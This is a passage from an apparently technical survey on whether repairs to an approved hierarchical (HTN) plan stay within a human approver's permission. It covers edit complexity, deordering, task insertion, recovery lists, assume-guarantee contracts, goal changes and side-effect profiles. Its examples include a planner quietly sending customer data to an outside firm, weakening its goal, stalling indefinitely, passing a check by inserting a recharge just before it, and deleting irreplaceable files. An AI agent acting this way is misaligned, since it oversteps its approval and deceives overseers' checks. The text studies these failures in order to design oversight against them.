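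The larger plan can always run by executing *begin*, then each helper directly followed by its action, then *end*. Adding the constraint that *end* comes before *begin* would force all of *N* to run before any helper, so the helpers could no longer help. The constraint may therefore be added exactly when *N* can run on its own. An algorithm that quickly decided whether the constraint may be added would thus also solve the known hard problem quickly.

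The check is easy if all linearisations must work. For each precondition, a checker looks for an ordering that would make it false. Such an ordering exists if an action that deletes the fact could come earlier and no action is guaranteed to restore the fact in between, or if the fact is false at the start and no action is guaranteed to supply it in time. This takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of computational steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the plan's size. A plan that already meets the stricter definition doesn't need even this check, because all its linearisations work and the new constraint only removes some of them. The answer is therefore yes unless the plan already contains the opposite order.

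### Adding, removing and replacing a single step

Behnke and colleagues analyse other small requests in the same way. A scientist may want to add a chemical analysis to a Mars rover's plan, remove a drive that would stir up dust, or use the infrared camera instead of the ordinary one.

| Request | Classical planning | HTN planning |
|---|---|---|
| Add one order constraint, with no other change | polynomial | NP-complete |
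| Add, remove or replace one action, with no other change | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Find any plan with two given actions in a given order | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |

PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. For the undecidable request, a program can list all possible plans one by one, but it may search forever if no suitable plan exists.

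Checking a replaced action is easy in classical planning because the checker only has to run the new sequence. In HTN planning, it must also determine whether the methods can generate the new plan, and the old decomposition tree may be useless for this. The proof takes any network whose derivation is in doubt and changes the name of one of its actions from *b* to a new name, *a*. It then adds a method that produces exactly this altered network, which guarantees that the network is a solution. Deciding whether *b* may replace *a* is now the same as deciding whether the original methods could have produced the original network, which is the general problem of plan verification.

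This second source of difficulty doesn't depend on executability, since verification is NP-complete even when no action has preconditions and every linearisation is executable. So the stricter definition makes it easy to add an order constraint, but it doesn't help with adding, removing or replacing an action. It also doesn't help when the planner may rearrange all the steps to accommodate a new order constraint, a problem that Behnke and colleagues prove is NP-complete as well.

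One of their requests resembles an ordinary failure. A rover carries two kits for analysing rocks, and a scientist suspects that one sensor in the first kit is contaminated. The scientist asks whether the plan is still a solution if the kit no longer supplies that sensor's result. The actions and their order stay the same, so the plan remains derivable and only its executability is in question. Checking this is NP-complete if one executable linearisation is enough, and takes polynomial time if all of them must be executable.

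### Why a small number of edits proves little

A system might limit repairs by counting edits. In the version that Behnke and colleagues study, the planner may make at most *k* edits to accommodate a new order constraint. Each edit adds or removes an action or an order constraint, and the result must still be a solution.

This problem is NEXPTIME-complete, which is provably harder than NP-complete, largely because the budget is written in binary. A budget of one million takes only 20 binary digits, so a short input can permit a very large change, and the proof uses a budget exponentially larger than the method library. Behnke and colleagues expect a budget of about ten to be more manageable in practice. With a small fixed budget, an algorithm can guess the edits and verify the result once, which puts the problem back in the same class as verification.

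The budget keeps the new plan recognisable to the user, but only the requirement that the result be a solution keeps it inside the refinement space. Without this requirement, the number of edits would be as poor a guide as stability to whether the plan still counts as the approved one. Dropping verifySnapshot takes only one edit but puts the result outside the approved plan, while changing from method 1 to method 2 before the copying starts takes at least ten edits and stays inside it.

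Sometimes a second edit repairs the damage done by the first. In a talk on their results, Behnke and colleagues mention the rule that every plan must contain as many *a*'s as *b*'s. Adding one *a* breaks the rule, and adding a *b* as well satisfies it again. The tolls in the city centre work the same way. A plan with one payment missing is incorrect, but a single edit can correct it.

### Removing order while keeping the hierarchy

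Until recently, research on deordering dealt with classical plans, where only the causal constraints matter. *Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* (Togarepi, Quenard and colleagues, 2026) adapted two of the classical algorithms to HTN plans. The adapted algorithms start from a finished sequence of actions with its decomposition tree, and keep every action and every constraint the hierarchy imposes.

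The first algorithm, HTN-PRF, goes through all ordered pairs of actions in the plan:

1. If the hierarchy requires the order, keep it.
2. Otherwise, keep it if the two actions interfere, meaning that one adds a fact the other needs or deletes, or that one needs a fact the other deletes.
3. Otherwise, remove it.

At the end, it puts back any constraint that follows from the ones it kept. (The printed test for interference looks only from the earlier action to the later one. It has to apply in both directions, or it would miss threat–producer constraints.)

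HTN-PRF is fast but keeps some unnecessary constraints. If two earlier actions both supply a fact that a third needs, it keeps the third after both, although following one would be enough. The second algorithm, HTN-MaxSAT, finds the smallest possible set of constraints by turning the task into a logic problem with mandatory and optional conditions. The mandatory conditions are that the hierarchy's constraints stay, every precondition has a supplier with no deletion in between, and no two actions swap places. The optional conditions are that each other constraint is absent, and a solver satisfies as many of these as it can.

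On the database plan, both algorithms would remove the 5 constraints on Notify and keep the other 31. The resulting plan allows six sequences, all among the 12 refinements. If the original sequence began with Notify and the mail server were down for an hour, the machine would have to wait before it could copy anything. With the deordered plan, it can go ahead with the backup and the copy, and only Switch has to wait for the notice. The plan needs neither a repair nor a new approval. A classical deordering would keep only the 10 causal constraints, and it would allow the sequence that switches off the server before the transfer.

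Togarepi and colleagues tested their algorithms on 71 problems from the 2023 International Planning Competition, using sequences from an existing planner called PANDA:

| Domain | Problems | Constraints removed by HTN-PRF | Constraints removed by HTN-MaxSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCP | 9 | 0% | 0% |
| Um-Translog | 22 | 5.57% | 5.57% |
| Transport | 11 | 12.15% | 12.15% |
| Rover | 4 | 17.95% | 26.92% |
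| Satellite | 25 | 27.67% | 27.67% |
| All | 71 | 9.84% | 9.99% |

The longest chain of actions that must run one after another became about 11 per cent shorter. The overall figures compare the average number of constraints before and after, so problems with long plans count for more. Weighting each domain's percentage by its number of problems instead gives a reduction of about 14 per cent. The 71 problems are only those that both PANDA and a comparison planner could solve. Togarepi and colleagues saw larger reductions on harder problems, most of which went unsolved.

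The range from 0 to about 28 per cent reflects differences between the domains more than differences between the algorithms. In PCP, every plan kept its original sequence. Where the hierarchy or the interference between actions already fixes the whole order, the machine cannot reorder any steps without asking the human.

Neither algorithm accounts for the stricter reading of method preconditions, which Oates showed how to enforce. Suppose again that method 1 may start only while traffic is low, that Notify raises traffic, and that the planner tests the precondition in a separate step. If Notify originally came last, HTN-PRF would keep it after the test but not necessarily after openLink. Notify could then run between the test and openLink, and the copying would start while traffic was high. A system that uses the stricter reading would have to add its locks before deordering the plan.

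Classical methods make plans more flexible partly by treating groups of actions as single units. Islam and colleagues compared seven of these methods on 3,345 plans from 46 domains, measuring *flex*, the share of action pairs that a plan leaves unordered. The simplest method averaged 0.247. A method that groups actions into blocks, which no outside action may interrupt, averaged 0.339. Another method, *block substitution*, replaces a block with a different one, which may contain actions that were not in the original plan. The new block must supply every fact that later steps took from the old one.

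Block substitution would accept upload and download in place of the three actions of method 1, because later steps need only the fact dataOnNew from them. The customer data would then stay with the storage firm. Yet allowing new actions raised average flex only from 0.339, which blocks had already reached, to 0.341.

### Letting the planner insert actions

HTN planning with *task insertion* does allow the extra closeLink. In Geier and Bercher's version, the planner first decomposes the abstract tasks and may then insert any actions and order constraints, as long as the resulting plan can run. The actions that come from the methods must appear in a permitted order, but other actions may come before, between and after them.

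In an example from *Refining HTN Methods via Task Insertion with Preferences* (2019), the methods produce a plan in which a truck takes a package to an airport, a plane flies it to another airport, and a second truck delivers it. The plan works only if the plane is already at the first airport. If it isn't, no method brings it there, so the planner inserts a flight to that airport before the package is loaded. The paper treats such gaps as signs that the method library is incomplete.

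Insertion makes planning easier in theory. Geier and Bercher proved that an algorithm can then decide whether any plan exists, which is impossible for HTN planning in general. With insertion, we can cut out any repetition in which a task contains itself again, and insert the lost actions one by one. The decomposition then stays below a fixed size, and so does the number of inserted actions, because a plan never needs to pass through the same state twice without doing one of its required actions in between. If *b* is the number of tasks in the largest method, *C* the set of abstract tasks and *V* the set of facts, then a problem that has a solution has one with at most

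*b*^|*C*| · (2^|*V*| + 1)

actions. For the database move, with one extra abstract task for the whole job, this is 5⁴ · (2¹¹ + 1) = 1,280,625. The limit is absurdly high for a job that takes nine actions, but it is finite, so an algorithm can try everything below it. Alford, Bercher and Aha (2015), in *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning with Task Insertion*, later found the exact difficulty. If every method has a fixed order and the problem contains no variables, planning with insertion is PSPACE-complete, just like classical planning.

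The approver pays for this. Geier and Bercher remark that an ordinary HTN problem specifies what must not be in a plan, while a problem with insertion specifies only what has to be in it. The following plan is acceptable with insertion:

snapshot, verifySnapshot, upload, openLink, transfer, closeLink, Notify, Switch, wipe, powerOff.

The plan carries out all five approved tasks in the right order and copies the data directly between the servers, but it also needlessly sends a copy to the storage firm and leaves it there. Similarly, in the toll example, a planner could insert a detour through the city centre without a payment, because a stretch of road comes with a payment only if the same method adds both.

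Some unwelcome insertions are ruled out only by accident. The machine can't insert an early wipe, because the old server would then have no data and the wipe that belongs to Retire could not run. But this depends on how the modeller wrote wipe's precondition. If wipe could also run on an empty disk, the early wipe would be acceptable.

Insertion also permits the clean-up after a failed transfer without requiring it. If we treat the executed openLink as an inserted action, the record is acceptable with or without closeLink.

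### A list of approved recovery actions

A narrower rule would let the machine insert only actions that the approver has accepted in advance. *Parsing-based Planner for Totally Ordered HTN Planning with Task Insertion* (Pantůčková and Barták, 2025) provides the formal basis. Its planning problems include a set *A*_I of actions that the planner may insert, and every other action has to come from a method. In the paper's example, the only method that fits the situation loads a package at one place and unloads it at another. The planner may insert only drive actions, and it adds one before the loading and one before the unloading.

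Pantůčková and Barták's program works in two stages. The first decomposes the tasks into a sequence of actions, ignoring all preconditions. The second gives this sequence to a classical planner, which must keep the actions in order but may insert actions from *A*_I between them. If the planner can't complete the sequence this way, the first stage produces another. The program is used to fill gaps that a modeller has left in the methods, but the same restriction could apply to repairs.

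Suppose the approver of the database move accepts a list that contains only closeLink. After the failed transfer, the complete record would be:

snapshot, verifySnapshot, openLink, closeLink, upload, download, deleteUpload, Notify, Switch, wipe, powerOff.

If we take out closeLink, the record still contains openLink, which is not on the list. Adding openLink to the list would be a mistake, because the machine could then open the link at any time, even at the end of the job. It is better to treat the executed actions of an abandoned attempt separately, as in the test for retries. If we take out both openLink and closeLink, the rest is one of the 12 refinements, and the link is closed before the retry begins. The rule therefore accepts the repair that seemed sensible and rejects the pointless upload.

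A bare list of names is not always enough. A machine that leaves the link open also passes, because it has inserted nothing. For clean-up actions, the list has to specify when the machine *must* use them. The entry for closeLink could require the machine to close the link before doing anything else if it abandons an attempt at Copy while the link is open.

An action on the list can also undo an approved step. Suppose the list allows the machine to restart the old server in case it crashes during the copying. The machine could then restart the server after powerOff and leave it running. If we remove the restart from the record, the remaining steps are a perfect refinement, but the old server is no longer retired. So the rule also needs the end-state comparison from the test for swapping methods. The restart fails this comparison unless the machine switches the server off again, and closeLink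 passes it.

Checking end states misses what happens on the way. Xiao, Herzig and colleagues (2017), in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with Task Insertion and State Constraints*, describe a robot that must always keep 10 per cent of its battery for emergencies. It has to clean the floor and then a table, and cleaning the floor uses a full battery. A modeller might try to enforce the reserve with a check between the two jobs. The planner then inserts a recharge just before the check, which succeeds even though the robot has already used up its reserve.

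Xiao and colleagues solve this with *state constraints* of the form (*t*, φ, *t*′), which require the condition φ to hold in every state between the tasks *t* and *t*′. With such a constraint, the robot's problem correctly has no solution. They also prove that these constraints do not put planning with insertion in a harder complexity class. In the database move, a list containing both upload and deleteUpload would let the machine send the data to the storage firm and then delete the upload, leaving no trace in the end state. A constraint that dataAtFirm stays false during method 1 would prevent this.

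The number of insertions needs a limit too. Pantůčková and Barták tested their program on 36 delivery problems whose methods don't specify how to find a route. The shortest plans had between 8 and 564 actions, and most of these were moves that the classical planner had inserted. So even a very short list can supply most of a plan's actions. For the database, an entry could reasonably allow a second Notify after a mail server crash, but customers would not want ten notifications.

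With these additions, a repair stays inside the approved plan if it meets five conditions:

1. Every inserted action is on the list, and the machine uses it only in the situation described there and no more often than the entry allows.
2. The machine has carried out every clean-up that the list requires.
3. The whole record can run, and all state constraints hold throughout.
4. Without the inserted actions and the executed part of any abandoned attempt, the record is a refinement of the approved plan.
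5. The end state is one that the approved methods could have produced under the same outside changes.

Suppose the machine switches to method 2, and the download from the storage firm then fails. The list requires deleteUpload here, so the machine deletes the data from the firm's computers. It has no methods left for Copy and has to stop. Conditions 4 and 5 apply only to a finished job, but the list is still useful because the machine can use it to clean up before asking the approver what to do next.

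The list takes less work than a separate method for each point where copying might fail, because the single entry for closeLink covers every point where the link is open. It is also short enough for an approver to read: "if copying fails, close the link first". However, somebody has to foresee the situation. If the machine needs an action that nobody listed, it must ask, even if the action is harmless.

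## Changing the abstract tasks or the goal

The repairs discussed so far keep the five approved tasks, even if they add actions between them. A machine might also propose different tasks, such as moving the customers over while the data is still copying, or keeping the old server instead of retiring it. Judging such a proposal means comparing two abstract plans, preferably before anyone works out the details of the new one.

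### Comparing the ways to carry out each plan

Let *L*(*N*) be the set of executable action sequences that refine the task network *N*. The *inclusion test* accepts a new abstract plan *N′* in place of the approved plan *N* if

∅ ≠ *L*(*N′*) ⊆ *L*(*N*).

In words, there must be at least one way to carry out the new plan, and every such way must also carry out the old one. If some actions have already run, the test compares complete records, including those actions. As before, only methods that were in the library at the time of approval count towards *L*(*N*).

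If applying methods to *N* produces *N′*, which Höller and colleagues write as *N* →\* *N′*, the new plan passes automatically, because any refinement of *N′* is then also a refinement of *N*. For example, the machine can replace BackUp with snapshot and verifySnapshot. A plan can also pass without such a derivation. Suppose the machine merges Copy and Switch into a task called Migrate, whose only method is Copy followed by Switch. No method leads from the approved tasks to Migrate, but the new plan allows nothing that the old one excluded. Notify had to precede Switch, so it must now precede all of Migrate, which leaves 6 of the 12 refinements. If the machine dropped this constraint, the plan would fail the test, because customers could then be notified after the move.

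No algorithm can decide inclusion for every method library, so a checker will often have to rely on a derivation.

### Comparing what each plan promises

Engineers who design large systems face a similar problem when they replace one component with another. They use *assume-guarantee contracts*, which Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues describe in *Contracts for System Design*. A contract is a pair *C* = (*A*, *G*) of sets of behaviours. For a plan, a behaviour is one complete run, including anything the outside world does. The assumption *A* contains the runs in which the outside world behaves as the plan needs, and the guarantee *G* contains the runs in which the plan delivers what it should. A component meets the contract if each of its behaviours in *A* is also in *G*.

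*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the usual definition of refinement between contracts. We first *saturate* each contract by replacing *G* with *G* ∪ (*M* \ *A*), where *M* is the set of all behaviours. Then *C*₂ refines *C*₁ if

*A*₂ ⊇ *A*₁ and *G*₂ ⊆ *G*₁.

So the new plan must assume no more and guarantee no less. Every component that meets *C*₂ then also meets *C*₁.

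Saturation prevents the test from rejecting harmless changes. Suppose the old contract assumes that the network rules allow large transfers, and guarantees that the data reaches the new server. The new contract assumes nothing, and guarantees that the data reaches the server unless the rules block large transfers. Both guarantee delivery whenever the rules allow large transfers, which is the only case the old contract covered. The new guarantee looks weaker because it includes an exception, but saturation makes the two guarantees identical, so the new contract passes.

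For the database move, we can use the lists from the results reading as the guarantee. But none of the required end facts comes from Retire, so a plan that never touched the old server again would satisfy them all. We therefore also require that the old server ends up without the data and without power. Suppose the approver doesn't mind the storage firm, so the list of forbidden facts is empty. The contract assumes that the old server starts with power, the data and the customers, and that nobody else changes this. It doesn't assume bulkAllowed, because method 2 for Copy works without it.

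There are six changes to consider. LiveMigrate is a new task that merges Copy and Switch. It mirrors the data to the new server in small pieces, passes on every change, and then moves the customers across. KeepSpare leaves the old server running with its data so customers can return to it.

| Change to the approved tasks | Inclusion test | Contract test |
|---|---|---|
| Split BackUp into snapshot, verifySnapshot | passes | passes |
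| Split Copy into openLink, transfer, closeLink | passes | fails |
| Merge Copy and Switch into Migrate | passes | passes |
| Merge Copy and Switch into LiveMigrate | fails | passes |
| Replace Retire with KeepSpare | fails | fails |
| Replace Retire with powerOff | fails | fails |

The tests give different results for splitting Copy because the new plan has lost its fallback. It works only if the rules allow large transfers, so it needs a stronger assumption than the approved plan did. The inclusion test doesn't detect this because it checks only whether the remaining sequences were among those approved. If the approver had forbidden dataAtFirm, splitting Copy into the actions of method 2 would also pass the inclusion test and fail the contract test, but this time because it would break the guarantee.

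LiveMigrate fails the inclusion test because no approved method contains its actions, but it delivers every listed result and needs nothing extra. Someone could still object that a live migration removes the approved plan's pause between Copy and Switch, when a technician could inspect the finished copy. An approver who accepted only the five task names could make this objection, but one who accepted the contract itself hardly could, because the contract doesn't mention the pause.

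Contracts also help when only part of a plan changes. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that works out what a missing component must do when the others are fixed. It does this by computing a *quotient*, the least demanding contract that the missing component can meet while the whole system still meets its own. If BackUp, Notify and Retire stay as they are, a quotient would specify what any replacement for Copy and Switch has to achieve. The tool uses a language model to design the missing component and accepts the result if the assumption held and the guarantee was met in every test scenario. This doesn't show that the component will work in untested scenarios.

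### Stronger, weaker and different goals

Each goal has a set of end states that satisfy it. A new goal is *stronger* than the old one if its set is a proper subset of the old set, and *weaker* if it is a proper superset. If neither set contains the other, the new goal is *different*. For example, "old server off" is weaker than "old server wiped and off". "Old server kept running as a spare" is different from both, because the server can't be running and off at once.

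A stronger goal always satisfies the guarantee side of the contract test. Suppose the machine decides to destroy the old server's disks after wiping them. The data is gone and the server is off, as promised, but the company has lost disks it might have reused. Wellman and Doyle argue in *Preferential Semantics for Goals* that goals alone are not enough for choosing actions. A goal separates acceptable end states from unacceptable ones, but one acceptable state can still be much worse than another.

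One remedy is to limit unwanted effects in the contract itself. The contract model of Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) covers non-functional aspects of a system as well as functional ones, so a guarantee could include a spending limit or a ban on destroying equipment. This works only for effects that somebody has listed. A stronger goal may also depend on a false assumption, for example that the company owns the shredder needed to destroy the disks.

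A weaker goal needs the approver's permission, but the approver can give it in advance. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) describes *oversubscription* planning, in which a problem lists several goal conditions with different costs and the planner chooses which to achieve. If the approver has marked wiping as optional, the planner can leave it out and stay within the approval. The same paper describes a more flexible approach that needs no such list. After a failure, the planner looks for a new goal that is close to the old one, fits the actions already executed and is easy to reach. But a goal can be close to the old one without being one the approver would permit. If closeness is measured by the number of facts that differ, dropping the wipe counts as no worse than dropping the notice to customers.

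*A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning* (Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues) focuses on results that other people depend on. In its example, a traveller flying from Phoenix to Los Angeles has told a friend about a long stopover in Las Vegas. If a cheaper fare appears, the traveller can change flights but is still committed to meeting the friend. The paper models such commitments as *soft goals*, which carry a reward for success or a penalty for failure. The planner then looks for the plan with the best total.

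The weights can produce strange results. In their experiments, the planner gains 500 points for achieving an ordinary goal and loses 1,000 for missing it, a difference of 1,500. It also loses 1,000 points for each action it leaves out from the old plan. All else being equal, the planner would therefore abandon a goal if achieving it meant leaving out two old actions. That may be acceptable when the aim is to limit disruption, but an approver would have to agree to the weights as well as the goals.

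### Doing less than the plan requires

A machine that does nothing breaks no prohibition, such as those against sending data to an outside firm or moving customers before warning them. In the results lists, it violates only the list of facts that must hold at the end, and it can put off that check indefinitely by never declaring the job finished. A criterion for repairs therefore needs a progress condition as well as prohibitions.

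*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the basic form:

**G**(*trigger* → **F** *response*).

**G** means "at every point" and **F** means "at that point or later", so every trigger must eventually lead to the response. For the database, the trigger could be the approval and the response liveOnNew. While the response is pending, a supervisor watching the run can't call the formula violated, because the next action might still produce it. The approver therefore also needs a deadline for the response, or a rule that the machine must report when it gives up.

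Replanning can keep a robot from ever reaching its goal, even if every new plan is valid. *Online Replanning in Belief Space for Partially Observable Task and Motion Problems* (2019) describes a robot that plans to move its base, move its arm and then grasp an object. If it replans after every action, each new plan may again start with a base move, and the robot may never get to the grasp. To prevent this, the paper requires each new plan to retain some of the progress already made. For an approved plan, we could require that the list of unfinished approved tasks never grows and that it shrinks within a set time. A legitimate repair that has to redo a finished task would then go back to the approver.

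The robot system in *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026) keeps its goal fixed throughout a task. Its evaluation determines success by comparing the final scene with the goal conditions, not by whether execution finished.

Stopping partway can also do harm. Pardo and Straßer point out in *The Goal after Tomorrow* that executing even part of a plan can lead to foreseeable violations of legal or ethical norms. If the database machine stops between upload and deleteUpload, the customer data stays with the storage firm. If it stops after Notify, customers expect a move that won't happen. An approval should let a machine stop without asking, provided it first cleans up what it can and reports which tasks remain. A machine that does this has stayed within its permission but hasn't carried out the plan.

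### Departing from the plan for safety

Some systems change their own tasks to obey standing rules. *R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) describes a planner with built-in *directives*, such as "avoid any red zone". Each directive is a test that flags unacceptable states. Before executing an action, the planner tests the current state and then the state the action should produce. If a directive flags either one, a domain-specific repair procedure returns a new task list.

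In their first test domain, five simulated drones cross a 20-by-20 grid to destinations chosen by a user, while ten hazardous zones appear and disappear. Suppose a drone's tasks are to move down and then reach the pink cell, but moving down would take it into a hazardous zone. The repair procedure replaces that move with the safe move that ends closest to the destination, say left. "Reach the pink cell" stays on the list, so the approved task hasn't changed. The new move comes from the repair procedure instead of a method, which makes it similar to an inserted action.

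Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compared this *adaptive* agent with a *compliant* one that ignores directives and a *nonadaptive* one that stops and waits for a new command. They ran 100 episodes for each type of agent at each of 11 rates of zone movement:

| Agent | Destinations reached, out of 5 | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 4 to 4.5 | 0 |
| Compliant | 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 |
| Nonadaptive | 2 to 2.5 | 0 |

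There were no violations partly because zones never appear on top of a drone and always have a gap between them, so looking one step ahead is enough. The nonadaptive agent scored low because its drones stopped and received no new command. A user who answered quickly might have got most of the stopped drones to their destinations.

In the second domain, a game character collects gold and avoids monsters. If a monster stands in the way, the adaptive character walks around it. If the monster is on the gold, the character abandons the assigned task, which changes the approved tasks. The user, rather than the character, then chooses another location.

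Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compare their agents to guide dogs, which refuse to lead their owner into traffic. The comparison suggests when such a departure needs separate permission. A dog needs no permission beyond its training to stop at the kerb, but it would need permission to take its owner to a different shop. If the approver knew about a directive, the approval already excludes the actions that directive forbids, so the machine can wait, choose another refinement or leave a task undone. Replacing a task with a new one requires further permission, because a directive specifies what to avoid and not what to do instead.

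Suppose a court orders the company to preserve the old server. A standing directive against erasing evidence would justify leaving out wipe, but not turning the server into a spare for daily use. Emergencies are harder, because there may be no time to ask and waiting may be dangerous. The approver could accept a few substitute tasks beforehand and specify when each is allowed. When directives conflict, the current version of R-HTN picks one arbitrarily. Its creators cite a proposal that disobedient agents should explain themselves, have defensible reasons and let the user overrule them.

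### Retracting decisions up the tree

A planner can also change approved tasks without a rule that permits it, when its search for a repair goes too far up the decomposition tree. Boella and Damiano, in *A Replanning Algorithm for a Reactive Agent Architecture*, repair a plan by retracting its most detailed decisions first. After each retraction, the planner estimates the best result the vaguer plan could still achieve. If the estimate is better than before, the planner starts refining the plan again. Otherwise, it retracts more.

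Their example starts with a task A, which consists of B followed by C. B has two versions, B′ and B″. C also has two, C′ (D, then E) and C″ (F, then G), and E and G have two versions each. The current plan is B′, D, E′, and D fails:

| Plan after retraction | New options | Changes the tasks if the approver saw B, C | Changes the tasks if the approver saw B′, C′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B′, D, E | E″ instead of E′ | no | no |
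| B′, C | C″ instead of C′ | no | yes |
| B, C | B″ instead of B′ | no | yes |
| A | another way to do A, if there is one | yes | yes |

So the same retraction can be a detail for one approver and a new plan for another, depending on the level each approved. A system can enforce this limit by recording the approved level in the tree and asking before it uses an option from above that level. Zaidins and colleagues use a representation that does this almost incidentally. When a planner receives a sequence of tasks, they put those tasks under an empty root that no method can expand. If the sequence is the approved plan, a search that climbs to the root reports failure. If the planner received the single task MoveDatabase instead, it could replace all five approved tasks without detecting that it had changed the approved plan.

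The planner can weaken the goal even without retracting any approved tasks. Boella and Damiano's planner maximises expected utility, so it can accept partial success and trade results against resources. It might keep all the approved tasks but choose versions of them that achieve less. A limit on retraction therefore needs a separate check on results.

In *Empirical Evaluation of a Replanning Algorithm*, Boella and Damiano connect retracting from the bottom with the philosophical view that people tend to revise the details of their intentions before the intentions themselves. They compared this kind of repair with planning from scratch in simulations of brewing, office mail and medical treatment. In brewing, successful repairs took less than 9 per cent of the time needed to plan from scratch, but fewer than one attempt in five succeeded. In the office domain, which has a shallow hierarchy,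 repair took about 40 per cent longer than planning from scratch. The medical results are not very informative, because about 90 per cent of the initial plans had only two steps. Since speed is an unreliable reason to stay low in the tree, a designer who wants to protect an approval has to impose that limit deliberately.

### Goals that arise during execution

*Goal reasoning* is the study of agents that change their goals as circumstances change. Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, use HTN methods both to pursue goals and to create them. Their agent *expands* a goal into a plan and can *re-expand* the goal into another plan after a failure. Neither step changes the goal, but the approved tasks can change when the agent formulates a new goal, defers the current one or drops it.

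The agent puts new goals on top of a stack, leaves the interrupted goal below, and resumes it later. This deferral respects an approved plan only if the order constraints allow the interruption and the agent does return to the goal. The agent drops a goal if it has become unachievable, which means doing less, or if it is already true. If another team had already copied the database, for example, dropping Copy would be sensible and would satisfy the results reading, but the refinement reading would reject it because the plan would no longer contain a copying method.

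Rizzo and colleagues tested goal creation with a simulated boat that surveys nine islands and rescues 18 tsunami survivors. Waves can wash rescued people overboard. One version of the boat notices at the base that people are missing and creates a goal to go back and search for them, postponing the rest of the survey. With unlimited time, it took longer than a version without this goal but saved many more people whenever waves covered at least 10 per cent of the grid. With a limit of 1,000 time steps, the two versions did almost equally well, and the extra goal gave a small advantage only in the roughest seas.

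Whether the search is a new goal depends on what the approver accepted. The search is a natural part of "rescue the survivors" but interrupts "survey the nine islands". Because Rizzo and colleagues generate goals with HTN methods, the tree can record which larger task a new goal serves. A checker could accept the goal if that larger task is on the approved list and the method that produced the goal was in the library at the time.

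Other systems involve a person when the goal changes. In *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024), a trainer can offer an alternative goal, and the system updates its rules to make the same choice in similar situations. The trainer's decision therefore also permits later goal changes, and the trainer may not know which situations will count as similar. *Argus* (2026) describes a runtime for language-model agents that makes each goal change a separate step. The loop that does the work can't rewrite its mission boundary, and each revision of the goal contract records who made it and its confirmation. In such a system, the database machine could change its method for Copy within the loop, but replacing Retire with KeepSpare would need a recorded revision.

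## Side effects the approved plan did not mention

A repair can keep every approved task, the approved order and the goal, and still do something the approver would have refused. For example, switching to method 2 stays in the refinement space but sends customer data outside the company, which the approver might not have allowed. To catch this, a checker has to examine the plan's effects as well as the methods it came from.

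### The effect profile

The *effect profile* of a plan is everything it may change in the world, including changes its abstract description does not mention. For a sequence of actions π that passes through the states *s*₀, …, *s*ₙ, we can write the profile as two sets of conditions, where a condition is again a fact or a negated fact:

- ever(π) contains the conditions that are false in *s*₀ and true in some later state;
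- end(π) contains the conditions that are false in *s*₀ and true in *s*ₙ.

For a repaired plan, the sequence is the complete record, including the executed prefix. Changes made by somebody else don't count, so the administrator's new network rule is not part of the machine's profile. The profile of a task network combines the profiles of all its executable refinements.

With method 1, ever(π) has nine members: snapshotTaken, snapshotVerified, linkOpen, dataOnNew, customersTold, liveOnNew, and the negations of liveOnOld, dataOnOld and oldServerOn. All of them except linkOpen are also in end(π). With method 2, dataAtFirm replaces linkOpen and everything else stays the same.

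The basic test compares the profile with a baseline *B* and a list *P* of further permitted changes, each of which also has an "ever" part and an "end" part:

ever(π) ⊆ *B*ever ∪ *P*ever and end(π) ⊆ *B*end ∪ *P*end.

Both halves are necessary. If a repair uses method 2 but drops deleteUpload, ever(π) does not change, and only end(π) shows that the firm still has the data.

The test limits what a plan may change but doesn't require the plan to achieve anything. The empty plan passes, and so does a plan that wipes the old server before Switch, which makes the same changes in a worse order. A checker therefore needs the refinement or contract test as well as this one.

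### Three baselines

The narrowest baseline is the *declared effects* of the approved tasks. Suppose these are snapshotVerified for BackUp, dataOnNew for Copy, and customersTold for Notify. For Switch, they are that the customers are on the new server and no longer on the old one, and for Retire, that the old server has neither data nor power. The approver can understand this baseline, but even the original plan fails it, because nobody declared that a backup creates a snapshot or that copying opens a link. The list of permitted changes has to include such by-products. Downward compatibility, the weakest criterion that Bercher and colleagues survey, doesn't solve this problem, because it allows undeclared effects.

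A second baseline is the profile of the original detailed plan. It already includes the by-products, but it depends on a choice the machine made, perhaps without showing it to anyone. If the machine had started with method 2, the upload would be in the baseline, and a switch to the direct transfer would fail the comparison because that transfer opens the link.

The third baseline is the union of the profiles of all approved refinements. It doesn't depend on the machine's first choice, but every refinement passes by definition, including the one with the upload. With no further permitted changes, the three baselines give these results when the machine starts with method 1:

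| Plan | Declared effects | Original detailed plan | Union of refinements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | fails | passes | passes |
| Switch to method 2 | fails | fails | passes |
| Method 2 without deleteUpload | fails | fails | fails |
| Method 1 plus a needless upload and deletion | fails | fails | passes |
| Technician carries a disk, then erases it | fails | fails | fails |

The fourth plan is not a refinement, because no refinement contains both the open link and the upload. It still passes the union test because each of its changes occurs in some approved refinement.

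The best choice depends on what the approver knew. The union is fair to an approver who knew what was in the library when she accepted it, though it adds nothing to the refinement test for her as long as the repair stays in the refinement space. For an approver who saw only five task names, it is safer to use the declared effects plus a short list of permitted by-products. If the list allows the snapshot to stay and the link to be open temporarily, the original plan passes and the switch to method 2 still fails, so the machine has to ask the only question that matters here, the one about the firm.

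### Temporary and lasting changes

The approver may accept some changes only if they are temporary. Weld and Etzioni (1994) introduced two kinds of constraint that make this distinction in *The First Law of Robotics*. In one of their examples, a program told to bring disk usage below 90 per cent does so by deleting irreplaceable files. In another, a robot fills a pothole and leaves its steamroller in the middle of a busy highway.

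For a condition *C*, the constraints are:

- dont-disturb(*C*): if *C* holds in *s*₀, it holds in every later state.
- restore(*C*): if *C* holds in *s*₀, it holds in *s*ₙ, unless the goal itself requires *C* to be false.

The constraint dont-disturb(not dataAtFirm) rules out method 2, but restore(not dataAtFirm) allows it if the machine runs deleteUpload. The constraint restore(not linkOpen) requires the machine to close the link after a failed transfer.

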